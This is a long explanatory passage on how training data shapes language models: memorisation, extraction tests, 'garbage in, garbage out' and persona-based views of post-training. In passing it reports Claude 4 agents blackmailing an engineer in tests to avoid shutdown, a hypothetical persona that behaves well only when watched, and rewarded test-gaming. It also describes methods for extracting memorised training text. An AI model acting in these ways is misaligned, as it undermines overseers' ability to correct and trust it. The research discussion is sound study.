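# Does what is in the training data end up in the model? Memorisation, generalisation and the limits of "garbage in, garbage out"

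## What training does with data, and five claims that are easily confused

A training corpus is the text or images from which a machine-learning model learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, the corpus contains trillions of words, mostly from the web, along with books, computer code and scientific papers. Without the corpus the model would be only random numbers, so people often draw conclusions about the model directly from the corpus. If the corpus includes a novel, they conclude that the model holds a copy of it. If the corpus is full of insults and errors, they expect a rude and unreliable model, following the old computing proverb "garbage in, garbage out". How far such reasoning holds depends on what training does with data and on exactly what someone is claiming about the model, because people use the same words for several different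 claims.

### How a language model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token an index number. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

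Training uses the same predictions, with the right answer to hand. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the sentence "Mary had a little lamb". From "Mary" alone, the model guesses at the next word. The training program compares the guess with "had", adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "had" becomes a little more probable in that position, and moves on to "Mary had". The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The usual measure of error, the loss, is for one token

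loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 costs 0.82, a probability of 0.02 costs 3.9, and certainty costs nothing. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The program then moves each weight a tiny step that way, in practice after averaging over a large batch of text.

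No step in this procedure stores a document. The same weights produce every prediction, so a change that makes "had" more likely after "Mary" also affects predictions in many other contexts, and later changes may strengthen it or undo it. When many documents change the weights in the same way, the model learns a general pattern, such as that answers tend to follow questions, but it may also learn a specific passage if that passage recurs often enough. Both lower the loss, which is all the procedure measures, so it doesn't separate knowledge from prejudice either. Learning to complete "The square root of 4 is" favours arithmetic, and learning to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" favours a fact about Virginia Woolf. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a corpus in which professors are always "he" likewise favours associating professors with men.

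### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting with the weights from the previous stage. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes this sequence for a model with about 375 billion weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About ten trillion tokens of the team's pretraining material are synthetic, meaning that software generated or rewrote them, so a present-day corpus is not simply a record of what people have written.

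Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction if the text being continued is a list of exercises.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective dataset. In the K2 model it used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code, instructions and records of AI agents at work. The name is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and Jurafsky and Martin leave it out of their list of training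 stages.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant, usually by combining three methods that use data differently. In fine-tuning on examples, the model still learns to predict the next token, but only in example answers to given instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. In one pair from the textbook, a parent asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone, and in the rejected answer, the model agrees. That answer is in the training data to make the model less likely to give it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, so nobody needs to have written a successful answer beforehand.

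Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, plus a further stage on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the post-training data for the same family as 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. A description of "the training data" that covers only the web text leaves out this smaller part, which developers choose most deliberately to shape the model's answers.

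Diffusion image generators learn from captioned pictures. Training adds random noise to each picture and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the added noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's description.

### Five claims about one recipe

Suppose a small food blog published a recipe for lentil soup, and the blogger typed two tablespoons of salt instead of two teaspoons. Someone who says the recipe "is in the model" might mean any of the following.

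- The corpus contains the recipe.
- The model has memorised it: the weights encode that particular text.
- Someone can extract it: they can get the model to output the text, exactly or nearly so.
- The model is capable of writing recipes like it when made to try.
- The model is inclined to write recipes like it when nobody steers it that way.

Whether the corpus contains the recipe is a question about files that a text search would settle, but outsiders can seldom run one. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 entries on language model releases for what their developers disclosed about pretraining. Developers stated the size of the corpus to the required standard for 37 entries, but properly documented its subject areas for only three and its languages for only two. None of the 27 entries whose developers released the weights but not everything needed to reproduce the model met the standard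 on subject areas.

The model may not have memorised the recipe even if it is in the corpus. Training may have used the page only once, among many thousands of other soup recipes, and left the model no better at predicting this text than at predicting a similar one from outside the corpus. This is probably true of most pages, because the training text is far larger than the weights. The K2 Team's model in the 7-billion-parameter class has 18 gigabytes of weights and was pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, a common rule of thumb, that is 88 terabytes of text, or nearly five thousand times the size of the weights.

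A memorised recipe may be impossible to extract in practice. Suppose a recipe is 120 tokens long and the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for similar recipes it never trained on. Over the whole text, the difference amounts to a factor of 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, which is very strong evidence that the weights encode something about this recipe in particular. Yet the chance of sampling all 120 tokens correctly is 0.6¹²⁰, or roughly 2 in 10²⁷. Always choosing the most likely token also fails at the first word that the model ranks second, and the output may then drift into a different recipe. A company can also prevent its customers from extracting the recipe by filtering the output, without changing the weights.

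Researchers do not always separate these two claims. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first gives a definition based on output, under which a model memorises a passage if it can reproduce it in the right context. The survey also lists a counterfactual definition, based on how much the model's predictions would change if the passage had been left out of training. Under that definition, a model can memorise a text that no prompt would make it reproduce.

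Text can be extracted from a model that lacks the related capability. The model can output the blogger's recipe word for word, including the mistake about the salt, yet be unable to adapt it for six people or replace the lentils with chickpeas, because reproducing a text requires only having memorised it.

It is more common for a model to have a capability without the inclination to use it. A model asked to invent a recipe with a typical typing error for a cookery class to find may well produce one with far too much salt, but the same model writes two teaspoons when asked for lentil soup. CSET gives a real example in which a base model continues the opening "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" with working code, whereas a polite request for the same function would probably get no useful answer. The model has the same ability in both cases, but only the first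 wording makes code the natural continuation.

Extraction requires memorisation, and memorisation requires that the text was in the training data in some form. Capability requires neither, because a model can learn to write a recipe for this kind of soup from thousands of others. A word-for-word match is weak evidence of memorisation when the text is short and conventional. Any model that has learned how recipes are usually written could produce "Simmer until the lentils are soft", so tests of memorisation compare training text with similar text from outside the corpus.

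### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The idea behind "garbage in, garbage out" is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculator called the Difference Engine in the early nineteenth century, recalled that members of the British Parliament had twice asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He said he could not understand the confusion of ideas that could lead to such a question. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces the idea to this remark.

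How the engine works explains the impatience. At each turn of the handle, it adds the first difference to the current entry in a table, then adds the second difference to the first difference. Starting from 1, with a first difference of 3 and a second difference of 2, it produces the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. An operator who sets the first difference to 4 by mistake gets 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and the error grows by one with every turn. The mechanism adds correctly in both cases and contains no information about which table the operator wanted.

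Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) traces the phrase to the Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957, the earliest printed use it has found. In that article, about Army mathematicians and their new machines, a specialist named William D. Mellin explains that a sloppily programmed problem gets an incorrect answer because the machine cannot think for itself. Garbage here meant bad instructions, but by October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase for bad information fed to a naval supply computer, the sense that stuck. Nobody knows who coined it. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, believed he had in 1958 or 1959, but in 2004 he questioned whether he really had, and the Hammond article predates both years.

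People used the phrase to assign responsibility. Zimmer (2005), in *GIGO (1961)*, quotes Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward, who followed it with "The system is only as good as the men who operate it." World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the phrase comforted a public worried about automation because it portrayed computers as dumb beasts that needed intelligent handlers. Others considered it an excuse. A letter to the Los Angeles Times in December 1961 complained that data-processing staff had coined "Gigo" to defend themselves, when a proper system should include controls that ensure correct results.

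The letter-writer had a point even about programs that apply fixed rules. A program that scales recipes from four people to six multiplies every quantity by 1.5, so it turns the blogger's two tablespoons of salt into three. A programmer can add a line that rejects any soup with more than a tablespoon of salt, but someone has to think of adding it. "Garbage in, garbage out" holds for such programs because a person wrote the rule and the data doesn't change it.

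### When the rules come from the data

In machine learning, nobody writes the rule for salt. *The Primacy of Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes the strong claim that the data are the specification and that every bias, gap or error in them becomes part of what the model learns. The first half of that claim is fair. The corpus now determines much of what a programmer would once have specified, so Mellin's sense of "garbage in, garbage out", in which the garbage was the program, fits better than the later one. "Input" can also now mean either the corpus that shaped the weights or the prompt that a user types afterwards, and one can be bad while the other is good.

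The second half goes too far, because a learned rule draws on many examples at once. For example, a corpus might contain a thousand soup recipes, of which 900 correctly call for teaspoons of salt and 100 mistakenly call for tablespoons, with nothing else in the text to tell them apart. The loss is lowest for a model that gives "teaspoons" a probability of 0.9 and "tablespoons" 0.1. A program that samples from these probabilities gets the salt wrong one time in ten, just as the corpus does. A program that always picks the most likely token never gets it wrong, even though a tenth of the recipes are wrong. If all thousand recipe writers had copied the same mistake from one another, both programs would get it wrong every time. The share of errors in the corpus therefore matters less than whether those errors are scattered or consistent.

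Errors may also correlate with other features of the text. If the wrong quantities appear mostly on hastily typed pages, a model achieves an even lower loss by predicting tablespoons after careless prose and teaspoons after careful prose. The quality of its answer then depends partly on the style of the prompt. Preference training further weakens the link between the quality of the data and the quality of the answers. Jurafsky and Martin remark that many of the chosen answers in preference data sets are not very good, and one of their examples falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies". Training on such pairs still seems to help, as long as the rejected answer is worse.

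## Three views of what the data tells us about the model

Researchers hold three main views on how much of the link between a corpus and a model's answers survives preference training, and whether anyone could see that link by reading the corpus. On the resemblance view, a model resembles its data, so the contents of the corpus are good evidence of the model's traits. On the swamping view, most texts have no distinct effect on the model, and later training determines how it behaves. On the selection view, the contents affect the model, but nobody can tell how just by reading the text.

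### Resemblance: a model takes after its data

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is, so developers cannot get rid of it without changing the design. Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a language model as a second distribution built to match the first as closely as possible. It is hard to achieve a close match without capturing some of what leads people to write as they do, including grammar, everyday physics and stereotypes.

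Resnik uses the word "nurse" as an example. At least in America, three things are statistically true of nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Being a healthcare worker is part of what the word means. Wearing blue just happens to be common among nurses today, and using it to guess who is a nurse does no harm. The dress is also incidental, but a party guest who assumes that the woman in a dress is a nurse, rather than the man in a suit, causes offence even if the odds favour the guess. All three facts appear in a corpus in the same way, as words that occur together.

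To see how this becomes bias, suppose that nine in ten of the pronouns referring to a nurse in the corpus are "she". A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 on those pronouns, while a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the stereotype, as it would with the textbook in which professors are always "he".

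None of this requires the model to copy sentences. Resnik points out that *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae rarely appear in the same text, but both often appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect the two hopeless battles. It could connect women with badly paid work in the same indirect way. In this sense, the model resembles the corpus as a whole, and a search for offensive sentences would miss much of what produces the resemblance.

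Resnik expects post-training to help only in part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from an automatic judge trained on people's ratings of answers. The raters are few, they have biases of their own, and norms can change faster than companies release models. Developers also hold the new model close to the original, because otherwise it can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high ratings from the judge. In simplified form, training maximises

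rating − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones, and β sets how much that distance counts. Whatever keeps the model fluent and knowledgeable therefore also protects its biases. Resnik cites experiments by Hofmann and colleagues in which models gave flattering descriptions of African Americans when asked directly, but still showed prejudice against people who write in African American dialect.

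Resnik concedes that the argument is not a formal proof. It assumes a single huge, largely unselected sample of human text, and Resnik accepts that the conclusion could change if developers chose their material differently. Developers have begun to do this, as the K2 Team's heavy use of synthetic text shows. Resnik also acknowledges finding surprisingly few systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory.

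The weakest step is the claim that a language model has no basis for telling acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones. People also write about the embarrassment of mistaking a female surgeon for a nurse, and a model needs some grasp of the distinction to predict what they write. Resnik allows that a model can describe the distinction, but replies that good answers to direct questions don't show that the underlying bias has gone. That reply is sound, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that pretraining rewards a model for knowing which inferences people object to, not for avoiding them.

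### Swamping: later training decides

In June 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist published *the void*, a long essay on the assistant character that AI companies have created. It argued in part that writing about AI turning against people may help bring that about, since future models will learn from it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, disagreed with this argument but with almost nothing else in the essay. Hubinger replied that such writing would affect what a base model expects of an AI, but that post-training would have "massively swamped" the effect.

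Hubinger's illustration has only two personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of misaligned AI in the corpus might shift their relative weight by "a couple bits or so", whereas post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. A bit here is a factor of two in the odds, and bits add up:

log₂(final odds) = log₂(starting odds) + bits from the extra text + bits from later training

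Suppose the odds in the base model start at 8 to 1 in favour of the good persona. Extra discussion of misalignment takes away 2 bits, which divides the odds by 4 and leaves them at 2 to 1. The chance of the bad persona rises from 11 per cent to 33 per cent, which anyone testing the base model would notice. Post-training then adds 20 bits, which multiplies the odds by about a million. They end at about 2 million to 1, compared with 8 million to 1 without the extra discussion. The bad persona is still about four times as likely as it would otherwise have been, but the risk is negligible in both cases.

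Resnik's limit on drift determines how many bits post-training can supply. By a standard result, training that fully maximises the quantity given above changes the odds between two answers by a factor of e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their ratings. With d = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, or 14 bits. With β = 0.5, it is about 7, or just under 3 bits. If the raters notice no difference, d is zero and the odds stay as they were after pretraining. So Hubinger can be right about openly hostile answers, which raters mark down heavily, and Resnik about dialect prejudice, which raters may never see.

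The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* reaches the same conclusion as Hubinger and adds that any single text is a tiny share of the training data. An essay of 5,000 tokens would make up one part in three billion of the K2 model's pretraining data. It also observes that Anthropic's model Claude does not act like the Terminator and shares its makers' concern for animals, which most writers on the internet lack. It predicts that post-training will matter more as companies devote a larger share of their computing power to it.

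They accept that a text can matter if it is very prominent in training. In one Anthropic experiment, fine-tuning on documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more on difficult tasks, although ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect. They also mention an expert's worry that a later model might identify with a particular model named in its training texts.

Resnik could accept the point about single texts, because a stereotype comes from millions of sentences. The disagreement is about how much later training can change a model, and here the two-persona picture depends on several assumptions.

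It depends on later training reaching every situation in which the model will act. Suppose some unusual situation gets only 1 of the 20 bits. The odds against the bad persona are then 16 to 1 without the extra text and 4 to 1 with it. The extra text therefore raises the chance of the bad persona from 6 to 20 per cent, and the corpus matters again. We cannot test this with the AI Futures Project's observations about Claude, because they mostly concern the ordinary conversations that post-training covers best.

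*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Hubinger, 2026) examines a case in which training did leave a gap. In tests, Claude 4 models running as agents inside a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team considered whether post-training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was missing training data. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat without the tools an agent uses, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the team trained a base model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement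 learning.

This shows that training on documents can change behaviour that chat training had not. It does not show that stories about wicked machines caused the blackmail, since stories about good machines might outweigh some other cause. The same team also found that training on a small set of chats, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, cut misbehaviour in such tests from 22 per cent to almost zero, although the chats looked quite unlike the tests. Later training can evidently affect behaviour in situations very different from its examples, but developers have to find out how far this effect extends.

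Another assumption is that the two personas behave differently during training. A bad persona that behaves well whenever it might be watched would give the same answers as the good one, so training would provide no bits of evidence against it. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Jan Kulveit similarly suggested that heavy post-training might produce a persona skilled at doublethink. Vivek Hebbar, also commenting there, doubted that training adds up evidence in such an orderly way, and thought the argument might reduce the worry only by about half.

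This view also assumes that later training improves the model's behaviour. Sam Marks, another Anthropic researcher, pointed out that developers with imperfect oversight will sometimes reward bad behaviour, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. Such rewards make later training more dangerous, but they don't reduce its influence on how the model behaves.

### Selection: the corpus supplies characters, and later training picks among them

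In that discussion, Marks doubted that filling the world with encouraging text about AI would help much. Eight months later, in *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommended adding stories of admirable AIs to the training data. They propose that post-training works on material from pretraining and describe how, but they don't deny that post-training is powerful.

To predict a story in which David quietly wants the job that Linda has asked for his help in getting, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. After trillions of tokens, it can predict a vast range of people and characters. In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats this as a probability distribution over personas, which includes many possible versions of the Assistant, the character that answers users in a chat. Each post-training example then acts as evidence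 about who the Assistant is:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give the training answer

Suppose the base model gives 90 per cent of the weight to an honest and competent Assistant, 9 per cent to a careless one and 1 per cent to a malicious one. Suppose also that, when asked for ordinary code, these personas would leave a security hole in it 1, 20 and 50 per cent of the time respectively. After five training examples with security holes that no user asked for, the malicious persona has about 92 per cent of the weight. Although the examples contain only code, the model will now tend to answer a question about marriage as a malicious person would.

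If the user in each example instead asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all three personas would supply it, so the weights hardly change. The code is the same in both cases, but its effect on the model differs because the examples suggest a different sort of author. Experiments agree with both parts of this prediction. Marks and colleagues also cite a model that, after training on archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

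If this account is right, the personas should exist before post-training starts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for them in 17 saved versions of a seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model. They had each version continue text about a character who intends harm and about a harmless one, averaged the model's internal activity in each case, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity while it writes makes the text more evil. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early versions still worked on the finished assistant.

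Post-training therefore adjusts existing representations. But while adding a direction shows what researchers can make a model do, it is weak evidence of what the model tends to do by itself. The team also did not vary the corpus, so the experiment cannot show which texts produced which persona.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that built a desired persona into the pretraining data from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, against 49.3 per cent for an ordinary model, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training had tied the assistant to the persona. Someone who tested only the base models on those values would have concluded that the data had almost no effect.

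Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can teach new abilities, and they leave open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from a persona. One of their own experiments counts against the idea that a finished assistant merely predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a sum about dice, which the model prefers, and planning to poison a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the dice task 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning task 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually stayed near even odds. They also expect that much heavier post-training could make models less like characters from their corpus, though they saw no sign of this during 2025.

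A further difficulty is that the account can be made to fit almost any behaviour. When an assistant insists that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, for example, the proposed explanation is that the model is portraying a sensible character badly. This is plausible, but the account makes a risky prediction only when someone says before training which character the data will suggest.

### Five points of dispute

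The three views disagree on five questions about a corpus and the model trained on it. Their defenders have not written about all five, so some of these predictions are extrapolations from their reasoning.

| Question | Resemblance | Swamping | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model retain? | The patterns of the whole corpus, and the wording of whatever recurs often. | Little of any single text, unless it is repeated or unusually prominent. | Mainly kinds of author and character, which it can learn without being able to recite any text. |
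| What does exposure enable? | Ability follows frequency, and removing a subject removes the ability. | Pretraining gives a start, and practice in later training decides what the model can do. | Pretraining supplies most abilities, but the assistant shows those that fit its persona. |
| What does bad data do? | It makes the model worse, roughly in proportion to its share. | It does lasting harm mainly when it is in post-training. | The effect depends on what the data imply about their author, so a few bad examples can do wide damage and many can do none. |
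| Do accounts of AI become conduct? | Yes: a corpus full of hostile machines gives a more hostile model. | Slightly in the base model, and hardly at all after post-training. | Yes, if they shape the model's idea of the Assistant, and most of all where post-training is thin. |
| Does inspection predict traits? | Yes, at least for broad traits. | Reading the corpus reveals little, but reading the post-training data and rewards reveals a lot. | Only for a reader who can work out what sort of character the data suggest. |

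Controlled experiments on the fourth question have had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on writing about AI had effects that weakened but persisted after post-training, but the tests in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found effects that faded in situations unlike the training documents.

The fifth question may be the hardest for all three views. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a model that came to favour owls after training on number sequences generated by another model that favoured owls. There was no mention of owls in the sequences, and it is hard to see what sort of character a model could have inferred from them.

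## How much text language models retain, and how that is shown

The question of what a model retains is the easiest of the five disputed questions to test, because researchers can compare a model's output with the corpus word for word. But to measure how much a model retains, they first have to decide what counts as proof that a passage is in the weights.

### The prefix-and-suffix test

In the standard test, a researcher splits a 100-token passage from the training corpus into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The researcher gives the model the prefix and has it continue by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. The test suits base models, since a chatbot tends to reply to the prefix instead of continuing it.

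Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that one greedy attempt misses much of what a model can reproduce. A model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the probability of a whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(suffix | prefix) = p(token 1 | prefix) × p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × p(token 50 | everything before it)

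The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of about 0.5 per cent. Researchers can calculate this without generating any text, because a single run of the model over the true passage gives the probability of each token given the ones before it.

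In one example, Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, ranks the true token first for the first 36 tokens of a suffix and second for the 37th. Greedy decoding takes the other token at that point, drifts away from the text and records a failure. After the true 37th token, however, every remaining token would again have ranked first. If a program samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step instead, it gets the whole suffix right 16.2 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

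1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so with p = 0.162, someone who tries 17 times has a 95 per cent chance of obtaining the passage that the greedy test recorded as safe.

Repeated sampling can extract much more training text than greedy decoding. The team tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. With the 2.8-billion-weight version, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the emails, while repeated sampling could eventually extract 9.04 per cent. The choice of method also reversed the ranking of two models trained on the same corpus. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

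With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from outside the training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4 per cent of the Enron suffixes had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 per cent of the unseen ones. The gap suggests that luck does not explain most of the Enron result, but the unseen emails came from a collection built for testing spam filters, and spam may be easier or harder to predict than office correspondence.

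### Comparing seen text with unseen text

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, make this kind of check the definition of proof. They begin with a deliberately absurd test. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open assistant model, the opening of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat the text word for word. It did so for 70.1 per cent of 3,000 entries from its training data and for 70.6 per cent of 3,000 entries written after its training data ended, which it cannot have memorised. In both cases it was copying from the prompt, but without the second set of entries, the first result could have been reported as a very high rate of extraction.

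The same mistake can go unnoticed in a more serious method. Other researchers had proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. With a slightly looser measure of success, a search on Llama 2 13B found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous 17-token line about the shots you don't take. The search also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The test therefore cannot show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have done so.

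The remedy is a matched comparison:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test for memorisation.
2. Choose controls, which resemble the candidates in source, format and length but which the model cannot have seen.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of the suffix given the prefix.
4. Set a threshold from the controls' scores, and claim memorisation only for candidates that score above it.

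If there are 999 controls and the researchers accept a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score, because the controls and the candidate together make 1,000 and 1 per cent of that is 10. The candidate must score higher than this threshold. If it is really unseen text, it is one more draw from the same pool as the controls, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It beats the tenth-highest control only if it finishes in the top ten, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening.

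The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the strictest possible rule is that a candidate must outscore all of them, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at 1 per cent should expect about 100 false alarms. In the "repeat after me" test, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and the researchers have no grounds for claiming memorisation.

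The team applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
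| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of greedy decoding, calculated from the unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus expected false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced text outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as training text. A test on training text alone would have counted all 7.54 per cent as extraction, though general predictability accounts for about a quarter of it. With 50-token suffixes, only one of the 5,000 controls matched, and that one turned out to contain training text. The method counts the candidate along with the controls, so it still gives a false-positive rate of 2 in 5,001, or 0.04 per cent.

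The longer suffixes give fewer exact matches but reveal more memorised passages. Encyclopedias often contain ten predictable tokens in a row, for instance in the full name of a sports competition, so a ten-token suffix suggests memorisation only if its probability reaches 0.95, an average of 99.5 per cent per token. A fifty-token suffix does so at an average of only 79 per cent per token, because such long predictable runs are rare.

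For a single book, there is no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues instead moved a 100-token window through the whole book in small steps and scored the second half of each window given the first half. They set the threshold at the highest score in a book that the same author published after the model's training data ended. They first removed passages in which the newer book quotes older text. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

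For Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ down to 10⁻²⁷. These are probabilities for 50 tokens together, equivalent to averages of 0.38 and 0.29 per token. Even the most predictable 50 tokens of an unseen book did not exceed the threshold. By this standard, the model has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In a fourth book from the training data, *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed.

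These percentages are less certain than the Wikipedia results. The team set each threshold using a single control book, so the method does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. A strongly memorised sentence can also push a whole window over the threshold, so that less familiar words in it count as memorised too. Still, when the team made the requirement 100,000 times stricter, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* fell only to 55.6 per cent, so most of the original figure does not depend on the exact threshold.

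### Completing text that the corpus does not contain

A model can also complete passages that it never saw in that exact form, and some researchers therefore distrust extraction altogether. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Given the first 25 tokens of a training document, the 1.6-billion-weight model could produce the next 25 exactly for about 150,000 documents. The team then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them.

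The researchers found near-duplicates, such as the same quotation with different punctuation, for every surviving sequence they looked up in the original corpus. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1 per cent, and what remained was mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model independently composing a distinctive passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and describes many of the completed sequences as software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different copies.

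In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues made models learn texts that no training document contained. They took a recent news article, a social media post and a company's blog post, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Even when random tokens had replaced about half of the original tokens, a model with only half a billion weights learned to produce the intact text. Searching the fine-tuning data for any run of several tokens from the original would have found nothing.

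Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, add the more general objection that a model can produce a correct output without having memorised it. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are training data for any practical purpose, since a model trained on a speech with one comma missing has still been trained on that speech. The controls in a matched comparison must therefore have no close variants in the corpus. A passage of easily predictable text fails the test because its controls are just as predictable. On this definition, the deletion experiment shows how hard it is to remove a text from a corpus, not that a model can produce a text it was never trained on.

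I find no gap in the reply as far as memorisation is concerned,

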